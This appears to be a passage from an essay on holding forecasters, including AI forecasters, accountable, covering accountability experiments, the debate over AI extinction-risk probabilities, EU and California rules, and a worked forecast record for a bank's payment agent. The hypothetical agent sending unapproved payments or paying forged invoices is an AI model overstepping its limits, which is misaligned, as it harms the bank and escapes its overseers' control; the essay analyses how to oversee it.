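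Many researchers have preferred process accountability, which holds people to account for how they decide rather than for the results. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people who had to answer for results became more committed to choices that had already cost them money. But most such experiments lasted a single session, and the experimenters knew the right answers.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, a ten-month tournament with 137 questions about world politics. They randomly assigned 1,850 people, all with the same training, to three groups. One group was accountable for its accuracy, another for its process, and the third, the hybrid group, equally for both.

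Half of the process score came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links their explanations included. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated the explanations without seeing who wrote them. The table gives the Brier score of each group's averaged forecasts, converted to the bank's 0-to-1 scale.

| People answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings of their comments that led the reader to change a forecast |
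|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, though it was larger on questions that appeared later in the tournament. For individual forecasters, the difference was only about 0.01 on the Brier score, and another measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. A separate group with no accountability did worse than the accuracy group by 0.49 standard deviations, but the two groups were not well matched.

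The result may reflect this process score more than process accountability in general. People can add links without making better forecasts, and Chang and colleagues accept that different guidelines might have worked better. The process group's comments changed readers' minds more often, but those changes did not improve accuracy any more than changes caused by other groups' comments. This is also grounds for caution when reading the reasons an AI system gives.

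People in the accuracy group could learn from more than a hundred outcomes. An AI forecaster with a long record is in a similar position, so an overseer can reasonably judge it mainly by its results. The bank's committee will see only one outcome, so its members should answer mainly for how they reached their decision. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, gives a further reason for caution, because it found that accountability generally did not improve people's judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

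Answering for a process is harder if an AI system did most of the thinking. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through what might happen. A committee that only receives a number loses this benefit, so its members could write down their own estimates and reasons before they see the AI's.

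### Public decisions

A bank can risk its own money on a number it cannot fully justify, but governments impose their decisions on people who may disagree. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments must therefore meet a higher standard of justification. They object only to using these probabilities in public policy, and accept that companies may find such forecasts helpful.

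They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **From past cases.** Car insurers can look at accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, the proposed comparisons include the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that could end civilisation, but they can estimate how often to expect one from thousands of small impacts and some physics. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
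- **From judgement.** In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting expert gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not make an explanation unnecessary, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to very different events. They also argue that track records cannot reveal exaggerated estimates of small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the better forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per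 cent sure of getting the better log score, and about a trillion to be as sure of getting the better Brier score.

They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable", which is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect it under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a probability below 1 per cent, and the two forecasters agree about all the others, so an overseer could ask only about the unlikely events. But this does not answer the first objection, because none of those 1,000 events would be much like human extinction.

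Hickman (2024) replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, writing in a personal capacity while working for Metaculus. Hickman argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers make those claims clearer than phrases like "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently. Numbers also let people say how they would respond to new evidence.

In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 per cent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had expected an attack, moves only to 10.2 per cent. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a risk of one in a thousand, implies an overall risk of at least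 one in 100,000, not one in a million. This mistake supports Hickman's argument, because we could not have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This usefully illustrates tracking a risk, but it is one successful forecast, chosen after the event, about a question that took less than three months to settle.

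The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a record of predicting AI milestones, such as economic effects, as evidence about future milestones. They also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. Hickman goes further and would treat success on short-term AI questions as a sign that a forecaster understands how the technology is developing, an understanding that also matters for the larger risks. We could partly test this by checking whether the forecasters who best predict AI's abilities also best predict the harm it causes.

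People who refuse to use probabilities still have to make judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman fairly asks by how much. They propose choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates. A government that did this could publish the range, so that critics would know which estimates would change its decision. For example, if the bank's checks cost 2,000 dollars, they are worth buying whether the risk is 3 or 30 per cent.

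### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety chapter for the most advanced models. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. They can do so in words and need not state a percentage.

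The Code may eventually produce more evidence for checking these estimates. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 EU officials met companies that had signed the Code and discussed using data on how people use the models to support risk assessments.

California's SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US safety law for the most advanced AI. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, but it doesn't set a minimum probability.

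California's law requires large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and to report to the state, normally every three months, on such risks from using their models internally. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California State Assembly's analysis notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million. California Legislature records show that an earlier version proposed $10 million.

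These rules do not appear to penalise an honest estimate just because it turned out badly. A developer that privately put a catastrophic risk at 30 per cent but published 3 per cent could break California's law, while one that carefully arrived at 3 per cent and was wrong probably would not. That seems the right distinction for a single event, but the ban could discourage developers from saying anything specific. A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggests that silence may be safer for a company than any statement about catastrophic risk.

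Developers' own rules also let them avoid numbers. Feakins and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases. A developer can write a safety case without giving a percentage. Feakins and colleagues also stress that engineers should keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. A forecast also needs updating if the developer changes the agent halfway through the 90 days.

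None of these rules was written with a possible loss of 40,000 dollars in mind. If the bank wants a forecast it can grade, it will have to ask for one in its contract.

### A forecast record for the bank

The record below assumes that human approval of every payment would cost 10,000 dollars and prevent a loss of 100,000 dollars, so the committee needs to know whether the risk of that loss is above 10 per cent.

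| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settlement rule | The event happens if, from 8 March to 5 June, the agent sends any single payment above 10,000 dollars that no authorised employee had approved beforehand. Smaller payments do not add up, and recovering the money makes no difference. If the bank adds human approval, a payment stopped at that stage counts as sent. If the bank switches the agent off early, the forecast is void unless the event has already happened. An outside auditor decides from the payment log by 5 July. |
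| Probability | 3 per cent without human approval. This is the median of fifty answers on 1 March from a named model version, with the prompt and settings attached. |
| Information used | A file dated 27 February with the agent's permissions, payment controls, supplier list and test logs. The logs include three unapproved payments that a control blocked. |
| Comparison groups | Same developer: 2 failures in 40. Payment agents: 3 in 12. This bank: 0 in 6. These counts use a looser definition of failure, and no agent in them ran on the new model. |
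| Rival forecast | 30 per cent, from another developer's system with the same file. That developer earns nothing from the decision. |
| What would change the number | A test in which a copy of the agent receives 200 forged invoices. If it pays none, the forecasts become 2 and 15 per cent. If it pays any, they become 12 and 40 per cent. |
| Decision | Whether to buy human approval. The committee trusts both forecasters equally, so its own figure is 16.5 per cent. It will buy approval unless the test brings that figure below 10. |
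| Review | 6 June, whatever has happened, or earlier if the developer replaces the model. |

The entry on what would change the number gives the committee something to grade within days. A forecaster who says 3 per cent now, 2 after a clean test and 12 after a failed one must think that the agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing the test:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3

By the same reasoning, the rival must think failure is 60 per cent likely. A clean test would therefore favour the first forecaster by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1, and a failed one would favour the rival by 6 to 1.

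Taking account of both the result and the new forecasts, the committee's own figure would fall to 6 per cent after a clean test and rise to 36 per cent after a failed one. It would buy human approval only after a failed test. By its own figures, a clean test is 65 per cent likely, so its average cost with the test is

0.65 × 6,000 + 0.35 × 10,000 = 7,400 dollars

Without the test, the committee would buy approval for 10,000 dollars, so the test is worth up to 2,600.

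If there is a loss, the board can use the record to check whether anyone was at fault. The developer is at fault if it ran the model a hundred times and reported the fifty lowest answers. If the agent failed the test and the committee still did not buy human approval, the committee is at fault. But even if the agent passes the test and everyone does what the record says, 40,000 dollars could still go to a stranger. The committee had accepted a 6 per cent chance of such a loss, so the board may find nobody to punish. The loss would still count against the first forecaster by 7.5 to 1, the ratio of 15 to 2 per cent, and the committee should add it to that forecaster's record before asking for another forecast.
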